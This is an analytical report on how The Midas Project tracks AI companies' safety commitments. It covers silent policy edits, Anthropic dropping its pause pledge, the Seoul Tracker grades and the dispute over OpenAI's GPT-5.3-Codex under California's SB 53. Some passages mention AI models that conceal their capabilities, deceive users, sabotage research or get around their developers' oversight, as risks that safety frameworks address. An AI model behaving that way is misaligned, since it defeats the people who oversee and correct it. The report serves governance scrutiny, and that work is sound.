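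Saved copies can be incomplete too. Anthropic says its list of pledges summarizes each one, but the archived copies from 2025 contain only the titles. The summaries were probably hidden until a visitor clicked on them. If so, Anthropic could have rewritten all eight summaries and the archived copies would look the same.

Executives also make promises in interviews, in testimony and on social media, where there is no policy page to compare. Clark's reply on X, for example, was the clearest statement of Anthropic's position while the pledge was missing. A watchdog can save such a post, but if the company later changes its mind, the post will probably stay the same, so comparing old and new text won't reveal the change.

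Watchtower's largest gap is that it misses changes in a company's conduct when the policy text stays the same. Some wording makes such changes easy. In all three versions of its page, Anthropic introduces its risk assessment methods with the phrase "we may employ the following techniques". The list includes testing by outside experts and checks before each release. Because the phrase says "may", the company could stop using one of these techniques without making the sentence false.

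Dai and colleagues' method of repeatedly questioning AI systems can catch some of these changes, but not changes to work that outsiders never see. If a company quietly shortened its safety tests before a release, the evidence would more likely come from an employee or a close reading of the system card.

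## Policy changes at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

The changes The Midas Project found at Google and Anthropic are better documented than any it has found at OpenAI. In March 2025, the press credited it with exposing changes to two Google pages and the deletion at Anthropic. For 2026, the main source is the group's own account. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes its recent findings in Model Republic, the group's publication for investigations. By then, the group was also using Watchtower to log alleged violations, including cases where the company had not changed its text.

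Journalists, researchers or the companies themselves brought several of the better-known changes to light.

### Google's wording on diversity

In March 2025, The Midas Project discovered that Google had rewritten the web page of its Responsible AI and Human-Centred Technology team, which researches AI safety, bias and explainability. Greenberg reported in *Google Scraps DEI Language from Responsible AI Page* that the old page had mentioned "marginalized communities", "underrepresented groups" and "equity". Google removed those terms and replaced some with vaguer ones, such as "varied". It did not announce the change and had not responded to The Midas Project's finding when Greenberg wrote.

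Digital Watch's *Google revises AI team's mission statement, removing equity focus* credits the group with spotting this edit first. The group had previously reported a similar edit to the page of Google's Startups Founders Fund, a grant programme. Google removed language about "underrepresented" groups from that page, according to Black Enterprise. Digital Watch doesn't say whether the group was also the first to spot that edit.

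Google did not explain why a research team should describe its work differently, but a statement about its workforce suggests a likely reason. In February, the company had announced that it would end its diversity hiring targets, and a spokesperson said that, as a federal contractor, it was evaluating changes required by recent court decisions and executive orders.

Neither page was a safety policy. The reported wording on the team's page described the team's interests and made no testable promise. Removing "underrepresented" from the grant page could matter more directly, because it changed who could get the money if the word was part of the eligibility rules. The news reports don't establish whether it was.

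### Google's pledge on weapons

Google made a more consequential change that winter, and there is no sign that The Midas Project found it first. In 2018, after employees protested a Pentagon project, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list, as quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Google ditches promise not to develop AI weapons*, included weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, as well as surveillance that violated international norms.

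*Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that Google's list of banned AI uses was still online on 30 January 2025. Google removed it on 4 February. Google now promises "appropriate human oversight" and alignment with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", as quoted in TweakTown's *Google backpedals on promise to not create AI for use in weapons*. A weapon prohibited under the old list could meet these new terms.

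Google defended the change in a blog post the same day. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", as Fortune (2025) reported. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a statement by an American privacy group, says that Google announced the overhaul. People therefore hardly needed a watchdog to learn of the change, but they had to have a copy of the old list to see how much Google had removed.

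### Deep Think and Google's promise to test again

The group's main complaint about Google in 2026 concerned a promise whose wording had not changed. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google commits to evaluate a model again when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

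The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson said that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these had raised no obstacle to the release. Seven days after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had probably been running on the new model all along, which would mean that users had access to an unannounced model for a week while Google cited evaluations of the older one.

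The timing makes that plausible but doesn't prove it. Developers can also raise a model's score by letting it reason for longer. A fairer comparison would have been with the previous version of Deep Think. But Google's promise depends on performance, so a large enough improvement should have led to new tests regardless of the underlying model.

Google's second answer implies that it did run new tests. If so, the remaining complaint is that it did not publish them, but the sentence Gallagher quotes requires an evaluation and does not mention publication. The group therefore has a good case that Google was unhelpful and that its first answer was incomplete, but a weaker case that Google broke its framework. The question came up only because somebody noticed the benchmark score and wrote to the company.

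### What OpenAI changed and who noticed

The group's best-known complaint about OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, also concerns existing wording. Fortune (2026) reported in February the group's claim that OpenAI had failed to follow the framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI called the relevant wording ambiguous.

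In January 2025 the news site TechCrunch noticed an edit to OpenAI's "economic blueprint", a set of proposals for American AI policy. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI revises policy doc to remove reference to "politically unbiased" AI* (2025), the first version stated that AI models "should aim to be politically unbiased by default". OpenAI deleted the phrase from a new draft. A spokesperson said that the company was trying to "streamline" the document and that other texts covered objectivity, including the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI did not announce the edit, but if the spokesperson was right about the Model Spec, the company had only removed a duplicate statement of the principle.

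The revision of the Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 was much larger, and OpenAI announced it. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported new categories for models that could replicate themselves or conceal their capabilities. OpenAI also stopped evaluating persuasion under the framework, although its recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explained that the company would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

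Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, found that the framework also no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments", he wrote on X, as Fortune (2025) reported. He was still "overall happy" to see the update, and pointed out that OpenAI had not strictly needed to make it.

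Adler's complaint shows that a company can announce a revision and still leave outsiders to discover some of the changes, and that one label rarely fits a whole document. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a tentative assessment posted online soon after the revision, praised the clearer structure and the new attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI hadn't said how confident it needed to be that its safeguards worked.

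A year later, OpenAI published new principles that omitted one of its oldest promises. In 2018 it had worried about a competitive race that left no time for safety precautions, and had promised that in certain circumstances it would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and help it instead. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written that month that the answer to the lure of powerful AI was to share the technology widely so that nobody held "the ring". That argument favours having several strong developers, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to stop competing. None of these accounts credits The Midas Project with discovering the omission.

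### Anthropic's second framework

The group has objected to Anthropic writing a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53 while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Anthropic could have used the older policy to comply.

Gallagher calls the new framework "significantly thinner". It defines levels of risk, she writes, but does not commit Anthropic to particular safeguards when a model reaches them. The Responsible Scaling Policy at the time did contain such commitments, but the law did not bind Anthropic to them. She concludes that Anthropic could drop its detailed policy at will, while the enforceable one left most decisions to its discretion. In her view, the company had treated the law "as an exercise in minimizing its commitments", even though it had publicly endorsed the bill.

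Her description of the result is more convincing than her account of the motive. Lawyers at almost any company would advise it to promise less in a document that a state can enforce, and publishing a second document did not reduce Anthropic's voluntary promises. But it made the next change much easier, because Anthropic could now rewrite the Responsible Scaling Policy without changing the document it used to comply with California law.

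### The end of the pledge to pause

Anthropic did so on 24 February 2026. The first version of its policy, from 2023, defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with the safeguards required for models of a given capability. According to the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures could not keep up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the pledge as covering both development and deployment.

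Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a different structure, with sections on industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap of safety goals, and risk reports with external review, plus an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* describes the new approach to safety as relative, whereas the old policy had "hard tripwires".

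Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision to TIME. As quoted by Landymore in *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*, he said the company felt that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He did not think unilateral commitments made sense with AI advancing so rapidly "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that the decision was a U-turn.

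Anthropic argued in the new policy that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic had hoped for regulation that would hold its competitors to similar rules, and blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" for the lack of it.

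Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the change inside Anthropic, gave a reason unrelated to competitors. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown, so everyone involved had a reason to find that the model was still below it. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. But that same month Anthropic wrote that ruling out one of its thresholds for Claude Opus 4.6 required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Subjective assessments are a poor trigger for such a slowdown when the company that would have to slow down is the one making them.

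This is a good argument for changing the old system, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to drop the pledge. For instance, the company could have kept the obligation to pause but let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Landymore suspected another motive, pressure from the Pentagon. On the day of the announcement, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive and demanded looser restrictions on military use of its models, with a $200 million contract at stake. The timing is striking, but the dispute was about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and dropping the pause pledge gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for. The policy also had a new structure and reporting system, which probably took months to prepare.

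People who follow AI safety disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence by a member of its staff, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Anthropic had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author admits that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique, considers among other questions how far the company had benefited from people's reactions to its promises. If employees joined or policymakers trusted Anthropic because they thought it would stop, a warning that few of them had read only partly excuses the company.

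Anthropic has kept revising the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July, but the main sections are the same as in version 3.0. In July, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the industry's retreat from commitments to pause as "moving the goalposts", according to Axios.

### The group's answer to Kaplan

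The Midas Project accepted much of Kaplan's reasoning about competition. Gallagher wrote that the policy failed because its requirements "applied to Anthropic alone", and that a company that pauses while its competitors race ahead will always be at a disadvantage. She noted that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted the outcome in July 2024. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns, so companies would drop the commitments once they became inconvenient.

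She drew the opposite practical conclusion to Anthropic's, arguing that if one company can't keep a burdensome promise alone, the law should impose it on all of them. Existing laws don't do this because they leave the content of a safety framework largely to the company. Independent audits would not solve the problem either. She thought Anthropic had designed its Frontier Compliance Framework to be easy to pass, so an auditor would probably find that it complied.

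Her model is American accounting, where an expert nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules companies must follow and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also cited a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who had answered the group a year earlier. Under their proposal, the government would define the results it wanted, and competing government-licensed private bodies would work out the technical methods.

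Gallagher responded to an objection from the policy analyst Dean Ball, who sees SB 53's flexibility as arguably a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to know the best standards. She agreed that policymakers shouldn't write the technical details, but thought Anthropic's conduct showed what happens when the companies write them. The harder problem for her proposal is that an independent body, though free of the companies' conflict of interest, would face the same scientific uncertainty. Accountants largely agree on how to measure revenue, but Anthropic's own staff found it difficult to say whether a model had crossed a threshold.

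She also predicted that the rest of the industry would follow Anthropic's example. To some extent, Anthropic was itself following others, since Google had written in its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025 that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. After Anthropic's February change, *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, published by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, said that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had a robust commitment not to release AI systems they considered highly dangerous.

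### When the company publishes the change itself

Version 3.0 could be discovered without Watchtower because Anthropic had published the document, its reasons and a changelog, and Kaplan had given an interview. Anthropic also records smaller changes. On 5 May 2026, it noted on a page about its safety goals that it had removed an item on data retention after deciding not to set a new goal. This kept its promise to announce such a decision within six weeks of finishing an internal report, which it had finished on 29 March.

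An outside log can still help when a company announces a change, because the company chooses how to describe it. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which sets out how it must protect the weights of certain powerful models from theft. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a "minor revision". Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections.

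An outside researcher objected that the change exempted Anthropic from defending against theft by any employee with access to systems that process model weights. Nobody outside the company knew how many employees had that access. If only a handful did, "minor" was a fair description, but if a large part of the staff did, Anthropic had lowered its standard considerably just before it had to meet it. The company's log recorded the change but omitted the information readers needed to judge it. An independent watchdog could have listed the date of the change alongside the date the standard took effect, and asked Anthropic how many employees had access.

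Promises can also disappear over several published versions of a policy. In 2023, Anthropic committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without publicly defining ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision, by then public for seven months, that had changed how the levels worked. A changelog usually compares a policy only with the version just before it, so a reader tracing an old promise may have to go through several changelogs. A log organised by promise would make this easier than one organised by document.

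The table lists the changes in wording or policy that the available accounts link to The Midas Project, including the deletion at Anthropic. None of them clearly strengthens a policy, although companies do make changes of that kind, as OpenAI did when it added new risks to its framework.

| Change | Silent or announced | Effect on the wording | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's White House commitments, by March 2025 | Silent | Weakened, later restored | The Midas Project |
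| Google's Startups Founders Fund page, by March 2025 | Silent | Reworded; effect on eligibility unclear | The Midas Project, perhaps not first |
| Google's Responsible AI team page, March 2025 | Silent | Reworded | The Midas Project |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Published openly | Weaker than the voluntary policy, in the group's view | Anthropic |
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, February 2026 | Announced | Weakened: pledge to pause dropped | Anthropic |

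## How the Seoul Tracker grades companies against their 2024 pledges

The Midas Project made the Seoul Tracker to identify companies that never wrote the policies they promised, which a log of edits can't show. Johnston published it as the AI Action Summit opened in Paris in February 2025, when the sixteen original signers of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments were due to have their safety frameworks ready. Each signer got a letter grade.

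### The five components

On its home page, The Midas Project says the tracker assesses "progress across the five key components" of the pledge. It doesn't name the components there or in the press release announcing the results.

The pledge contains eight numbered commitments. The first five concern identifying and managing risk, and the other three concern internal accountability, public openness and the role of outsiders. The home page says the signers promised "red line" policies for evaluating risk, and the first five commitments are the most likely match for that description. In AGORA's copy of the pledge, those five are roughly as follows.

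| Commitment | What the company promised | What a grader would look for |
|---|---|---|
| I. Risk assessment | Assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including before release | Which risks the company tests for, on which models and when |
| II. Thresholds | Define the point at which a risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it | A line that an outsider could tell a model had crossed |
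| III. Mitigations | Explain how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risk below the threshold | Specific safeguards linked to specific dangers |
| IV. Procedures | Set out what it will do if a model reaches the threshold, and stop if no safeguard is enough | A clear commitment to halt, and who decides |
| V. Improvement | Keep investing in its ability to do the first four | Evidence of research, reviews and revisions |

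The fourth is the most demanding. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls the promise to stop a "strong pre-commitment" because it puts preventing an emergency ahead of commercial pressure to release a model. The fifth is much easier to meet on paper, since almost any large developer can point to some spending on safety research.

If these are the tracker's five components, a company could get a good grade without saying who is responsible for safety internally, or how governments and academics will help judge its risks. Both are among the pledge's last three commitments.

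### From five judgements to one letter

Johnston told readers not to take the grades too seriously. He called them "one opinionated take on the quality of the commitments as written", and said they also reflected how companies had implemented the commitments where there was evidence. The grades therefore depend mostly on the published text. Conduct counts only when outsiders can see it, so a company that journalists follow closely has more chances to lose marks than an obscure one with an equally good framework.

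The pledge encourages this emphasis on documents. According to the copy of the text in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, its signers agreed "to demonstrate how they have achieved this by publishing a safety framework", so the framework is the first evidence to read when checking whether they kept the pledge.

The group doesn't explain in its announcements how it combines five judgements into one letter grade. Six companies fulfilled every component, yet no company got higher than a B-, so the grade must depend on more than whether each component is present, presumably on how good each one is.

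The missing formula could make a large difference to a company's overall grade. Suppose a framework deserved an A on four of the five components and an F on the other, because it never committed the company to stop. On the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0, the average would be 3.2, or roughly a B. But the company would have left out the most important promise in the pledge, and a grader who treated all five components as compulsory could reasonably fail it.

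It is also unclear how many people assigned the grades. Johnston wrote that he had made the tracker, and asked readers to tell him if anything surprised them or he had missed something important. Jimmy Pham, then the group's programme manager, spoke for it in the press release. Neither mentioned a second person scoring the frameworks independently. The two scorers in Wang, Huang and colleagues' study often disagreed even on yes-or-no items, so another careful reader could easily have given some of the sixteen companies a different grade.

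### The results of February 2025

The Midas Project (2025) announced the results on 19 February. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Ten of the sixteen companies, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had failed to fulfil every component publicly.

The group found weaknesses in the better frameworks too. It called every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's. But it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with covering the dangers that safety experts worry about, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own or only pretend to share their developers' aims.

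The press release gives an individual grade only for Anthropic. The ITU's 2025 report cites the tracker and divides the ten companies that failed into four that had partly complied and six that had fallen short, which matches the number of Fs.

It also matches the number of original signers missing from METR's later list of published frameworks: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. These are probably the companies that got an F. If so, Meta and xAI, which had both published something, were among the four that partly complied. This is less certain for IBM and Samsung, because METR noted in March 2025 that both had published "similar documents" in response to the pledge, though it did not count these as safety frameworks. The Midas Project may have graded them more generously, or graded another company more harshly.

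Mistral's absence was the most conspicuous because it is France's leading AI developer and the summit was in Paris. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford was glad that companies were still acting on their voluntary commitments, then asked, "where is France's Mistral?"

An F is a fair grade for a company that published nothing, since every signer had promised to publish. But the grade is a poor measure of how dangerous the company is. A signer that doesn't build especially powerful models can get an F while posing less risk than Anthropic, which ranked first.

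Johnston planned to keep the tracker updated "for the foreseeable future". The latest grades with a clear date are from February 2025, so it is hard to tell how well he has done so. The group's home page still says the deadline "has now arrived", though it also advertises later projects such as Model Republic. The page mentions only the original sixteen signers. By November 2025 there were twenty, and eight of them, including all three from China, had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

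Several companies have since changed the policies the tracker grades. OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. Anthropic's change directly affects the fourth component, so the company's B- is a poor guide to its current policy.

### xAI on each component

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, is a useful company to work through because it published a draft and then several fuller policies. The Midas Project did not give xAI's score for each component in its announcement. What follows applies the wording of the pledge to what xAI wrote.

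The draft that xAI (2025) published on 10 February could receive partial credit at best for risk assessment. It addressed two broad categories of risk, but xAI expected it to apply only to "future models not currently in development", while the pledge calls for assessment throughout a model's life. The draft therefore left out every Grok model that xAI was already selling or training, probably including the next one it would release.

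xAI did better on thresholds in August, when xAI (2025) published a policy that covered malicious use and loss of control and referred to "quantitative thresholds". A number is easier to check than a word like "severe". But xAI described its thresholds, metrics and procedures as ones it "may utilize" to make its models safer. A company that only may use a threshold has kept the option of ignoring it.

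For mitigations, the framework that xAI (2025) published on 31 December is more informative. xAI sorted the behaviour it tests for and tries to control into three groups:

- how easily people can abuse a model, for example by talking it out of its safeguards
- bad tendencies of the model itself, such as deceiving its user
- abilities that are useful for both good and harm, such as hacking.

xAI reasoned that different behaviour raises different risks. A model that gets better at hacking is more likely to become a rogue AI, but hardly more likely to help a bioterrorist. This is a sensible way to match safeguards to dangers. To earn full credit, xAI would also have to explain which safeguards keep each risk below its threshold.

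The fourth component covers what xAI will do when a model reaches a threshold. The phrase "may utilize" is a problem here too, because it allows xAI to halt a release but doesn't oblige it to. To satisfy the pledge, the policy would need to commit xAI not to develop or release a model that it could not make safe enough.

The fifth component shows how much a grade can depend on whether the grader looks at a company's written policy or its conduct. In August xAI wrote that it planned to "continuously review and adjust" its policy, which is roughly what the pledge requires. By then it had missed the deadline for its first promised revision by more than three months.

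### The deadline xAI set itself

In its February draft, xAI planned to release an updated version "within three months", which meant by 10 May 2025. The Midas Project pointed out that xAI had missed this deadline. TechCrunch reported the news on 13 May in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025), and *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) followed a day later.

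Both articles place the February summit in Seoul instead of Paris, so the second probably relied on the first and adds little confirmation. But the claim was unusually easy to check, because anyone could read the promise in xAI's draft, count three months and look for a new version. Software that compares web pages would not have detected the problem, because xAI had published nothing new.

xAI also issued a copy of the draft dated 20 February, which repeated the plan to update the policy within three months (xAI, 2025). Counting from that date would move the deadline to 20 May, so the first articles would have been about a week early. xAI missed the later deadline too, by exactly three months.

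The missed May date mattered because xAI already owed the work in February, the deadline set by the Seoul pledge. It had met that deadline only with a draft that left out its existing models, then gave itself three more months to finish and did not. Missing the May date did not in itself break the pledge, though. xAI had written only that it "planned" to publish an update, and companies often finish documents late.

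xAI kept releasing models in the meantime. In July it launched Grok 4 without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported for Fortune. The public therefore had neither a finished policy explaining how xAI would test the model nor a report of what it had found. Musk had once called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

xAI published the finished policy on 20 August, 102 days after the original deadline. The Midas Project had helped to make the delay public, but there is no good evidence that it sped up publication. The policy came out three months after the articles in May, and by then xAI had also faced criticism over Grok 4.

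The law probably had more influence on the next version. xAI published its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework on 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect in California. The 30 June 2026 edition (xAI, 2026) also used terms from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under SB 53, xAI can no longer merely plan to publish.

### Whether a framework full of disclaimers counts

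When Johnston published the tracker, he noted that two of the frameworks released just before the Paris summit contained conditions that seemed to let the company out of its own promises. He wasn't sure that such documents fulfilled the pledge at all.

Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against theft as far as this was "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The first condition is harmless, since no company can do the impossible. The second worried Johnston because Meta would decide what was commercially practicable. He took this to mean that Meta would protect its models when doing so was in its interest, as companies do anyway.

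Google said its own adoption might depend on what other organisations did. It argued that some safeguards do much less good if only one developer applies them, so it described them as recommendations for the whole industry. Johnston objected that the companies had not made their Seoul promises conditional on anyone else's behaviour.

The pledge mostly supports him on this point. It lets companies revise their approach openly, but the promise not to develop or release a model whose risks they can't reduce enough has no exception for when a competitor is doing worse. A company that claims such an exception in its framework has weakened the promise.

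Google's framework still deserves some credit. Google had published it on time, with thresholds and safeguards that outsiders could read and criticise, and Mistral had not done the same. A pass/fail grade would treat Google's framework as equal to either an unconditional one or publishing nothing. Letter grades handle this better, provided readers can see how much a disclaimer lowered the grade.

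Anthropic had at one point described some of its future safeguards as anticipated rather than binding. Johnston suggested that Google and Meta label their frameworks the same way if that was how they meant them.

He also came to doubt two popular arguments for voluntary frameworks. One was that they would start a "race to the top", which he had hoped for, but he saw little urgency or rigour. The other was that companies would try out different practices and lawmakers could then adopt the best, but he thought the frameworks differed mainly in how vague companies could be while still claiming to manage risk.

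Even a company with an unconditional framework may not keep the rest of its pledge. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*). PauseAI, where Johnston had been a board member, published the letter. The accusation concerned not the framework but a separate promise in the pledge to report publicly on models' capabilities and risks.

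The Midas Project's later work gives more weight to companies' conduct. Using evidence from Watchtower, Gallagher wrote in 2026 that when safety commitments get in the way of releasing a model, "the commitments seem to give way".

### How other assessments compare

METR offers the simplest comparison, a list of companies that have published a framework. An early edition of its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven companies, including Meta and xAI, and marked xAI's policy as a draft. By December 2025, METR had added Nvidia and removed xAI's draft label.

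METR's list and the Seoul Tracker can seem to contradict each other. Ten of the sixteen original signers have published a framework according to METR, yet ten of the sixteen failed to keep their promise according to the tracker. These counts can both be true because METR checks only whether a document exists, while The Midas Project checks whether it contains everything the company promised. METR's test leaves less room for opinion, but a company can pass it with a very weak document.

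A later edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* links to a Federation of American Scientists article criticising the frameworks, and summarises it as describing "underspecified risk thresholds" and safeguards that were not cautious enough. The Midas Project had found similar problems at all the companies it graded.

Researchers who scored twelve frameworks in December 2025 reached a similar conclusion by a more detailed method. They compared each framework item by item with good practice in risk management and gave percentages instead of letters. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. The companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most scored close to zero on committing to look for dangers not yet identified, since they tended to focus on a fixed list such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Safeguards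 against losing control of a model were also badly underdeveloped.

The same researchers calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every item would still get only a little over half the marks. This suggests that the tracker's low grades are not simply the result of harsh marking by Johnston, because even the best parts of all twelve frameworks put together fall far short of an ideal one. Companies could still improve a great deal by copying one another. Scores also depend heavily on the standard used, and a grader who compared companies only with the best of their competitors would have given higher marks.

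Another advantage of the item-by-item method is that a company with a low percentage on risk tolerance knows what to fix, whereas a company with a C may not. But when a framework is split into many items, a trivial omission can count as much as a missing promise to stop, unless the scorers weight the items carefully.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is broader still, covering six domains that include a company's safety framework, how it assesses risk and how it governs itself. Anthropic came first in five domains, and OpenAI came first in risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. Axios reported overall grades of C+ for Anthropic and C for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek failed.

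| Company | Seoul Tracker, February 2025 | METR's list, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B-, the highest grade | Listed | C+, first place |
| OpenAI | No higher than B- | Listed | C |
| Google DeepMind | No higher than B- | Listed | C |
| Meta | Did not fulfil every component | Listed | Fourth place |
| xAI | Did not fulfil every component | Listed | Fail, seventh place |
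| Mistral AI | Did not fulfil every component | Not listed | Fail |
| DeepSeek | Not a signer | Not listed | Fail |

The two sets of grades agree most at the top and bottom. Anthropic leads both, and Mistral does badly in both. Anthropic's grade is one step lower in the index, but this doesn't show that the company got worse, because the graders used different criteria more than a year apart.

The agreement is also less reassuring than it would be if the graders had nothing in common. Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and his fund promised The Midas Project its largest early grant. There is no sign that this affected any grade, but the two organisations worry about much the same risks and probably favour the same kind of document. Both also rely heavily on what companies publish. The institute cites relatively strong transparency as one reason for Anthropic's lead, so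 an equally careful company that disclosed less would have done worse.

Meta and xAI show why the rankings differ in the middle. Between the institute's previous index and its summer index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Yet the reviewers thought Meta had weakened or dropped its commitment to pause. A company can weaken the central promise of the Seoul pledge and still rise in the index if it improves in other domains or its rivals decline. xAI still failed, although its framework in July 2026 was much fuller than the draft The Midas Project had graded.

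## The claim that OpenAI broke California's AI safety law

In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company released on 5 February. This is probably the group's most serious accusation. It depends on one line in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that the group and the company interpret differently.

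### What SB 53 requires and what a violation costs

The relevant duties apply to large developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines these as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. OpenAI says it complies with the law and does not claim to be exempt.

Such a company must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company also must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework.

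A company can violate the law without causing any harm, since failing to follow its own framework is enough. The ban on misleading statements has an exception for statements that were honest and reasonable under the circumstances, but the duty to follow the framework does not. If OpenAI sincerely misunderstood its own document, that would help it more against the charge of making misleading statements than against the charge of failing to follow its framework.

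Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it, so The Midas Project could publish its evidence but not take OpenAI to court. Gallagher argues that the maximum does little to deter a company valued at $730 billion. A ruling that OpenAI had broken the law would probably hurt its reputation more than its finances.

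### The line about misaligned models

A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists dangerous capabilities, the risk each one creates and the safeguards it requires. A model rated High for biology needs security controls and protection against misuse. A model rated High for cybersecurity needs both of these, plus "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment".

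A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. The requirement concerns OpenAI's internal use of the model, so any violation would have begun when employees started using it on a large scale, possibly before the public release.

Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is more cautious, stating that the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level but could not rule it out, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI treated the model as High and wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards".

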